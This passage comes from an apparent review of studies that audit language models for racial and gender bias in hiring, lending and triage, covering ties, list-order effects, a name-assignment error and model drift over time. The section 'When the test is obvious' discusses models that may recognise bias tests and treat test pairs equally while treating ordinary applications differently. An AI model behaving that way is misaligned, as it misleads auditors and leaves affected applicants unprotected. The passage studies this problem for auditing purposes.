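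| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted effect, but those for the two smaller planted effects were not distinguishable from zero, and the disputed effects are about that small. The check also starts from the rankings, so it can't show whether the models detected the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge they did not measure.

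They also ran Lukk's original appeals through the same five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, but both results could be due to chance. The reversal might therefore depend on something about those appeals. It might also depend on whether the instructions allow ties, because a model that must rank four identical applications has to use something arbitrary, such as their position in the list.

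### When the test is obvious

An employer who realises that two applicants are testers may treat them equally and go on discriminating against other applicants. A language model can do the same without intending to deceive, if its training included many bias tests with the approved answers. If the model then treats an obvious test pair equally, that doesn't show how it treats ordinary applications, however often the test is repeated. A result favouring the minority applicant may also be misleading, if training has made the model overcorrect when race is conspicuous.

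Lukk considers this a possible reason for the equal shares of money, but also mentions a more charitable one, that claimants with identical needs should get identical amounts. Lukk argues that the equal division is specific to race and gender, because models rarely divided the money equally when only the cause of the claimant's need varied. But most people consider the cause of someone's need relevant to how much help they deserve, so this comparison doesn't show how models treat an irrelevant difference.

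Vohra and Ravikiran included irrelevant differences. They also asked the models afterwards, in an open question, what each request was for:

| Four applications to rank | Tied | Described as a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different content, names of different races | 0% | 2% |
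| Different content, names from one group | 0% | 5% |

The models tied applications that differed only in a hobby as reliably as those that differed only in race, so the ties aren't specific to protected attributes. The models may have tied them because they recognized a test or because the applications were equally good. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models described both kinds of set as bias tests equally often. Either way, sets that always tie can't be used to estimate bias, and all the ranking results above come from applications with different content.

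It is hard to measure whether models recognise a bias test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a bias test, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised racial comparisons. But they also chose it for 74 per cent of the sets in which all the names came from one group, with no racial or gender difference to detect, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

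A tester can avoid an obvious comparison by sending each version in a separate request, as Gao and colleagues did. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the open question about single profiles, the models never described the request as a bias test.

### List position and an error in the check

The order of the applications also mattered. The application at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings was 0.049. That difference could be chance, so we can say only that list position mattered about as much as any demographic effect. A tester who always put the white applicant first could therefore mistake the effect of order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran prevented this by listing applicants of each race equally often in every position.

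They did make a different mistake when they tested whether rewording the instructions changed the results. In the test of one new wording, the Black names ended up on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. Under the new wording, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names, a far larger gap than any in the main study.

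The cause was how the program assigned names to applications. Suppose a tester has 12 applications and a list of names that alternates between Black and white, and goes through both in order, starting again whenever either runs out. If the number of names is even, every odd-numbered application will get a Black name and every even-numbered one a white name. If the odd-numbered applications happen to be weaker, a Black name will seem to lower the score. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.01. A new run that gave each application the same number of names from every group confirmed this. A matched-pair test is supposed to prevent this error, and the researchers caught it only because they checked which applications each group had received.

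### Why the audits disagree

The choice of model explains some of the conflict, since GPT-3.5-turbo leaned in the opposite direction from most of the later models in the résumé audit. It can't explain all of it, because earlier audits reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5 alone. The form of the question is a plausible reason for that disagreement, but the reversal that Lukk found has not reappeared in hiring, and the evidence from lending and triage is too imprecise to show whether question form is responsible.

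More generally, two careful audits can easily disagree about which group a model favours, particularly if they use different cues, because the average differences in most current models are small and ordinary design choices have effects at least as large. In Gemma 3's pain ratings, a single name, Greg Baker, could have produced a bias against white men. Uneven applications produced an apparent gap of 0.32 points where the main study had found 0.047 in the other direction. This explanation fits averages better than individual decisions, because a model with a tiny average gap may still change its answer for hundreds of applicants.

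Results can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as venture investors and varied the founder's gender, origin and university while keeping the pitch the same. The test ran three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. An applicant challenging a particular rejection needs a test of the model version, prompt and answer format the employer used at the time, but the provider may have withdrawn that version before the applicant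 complains.
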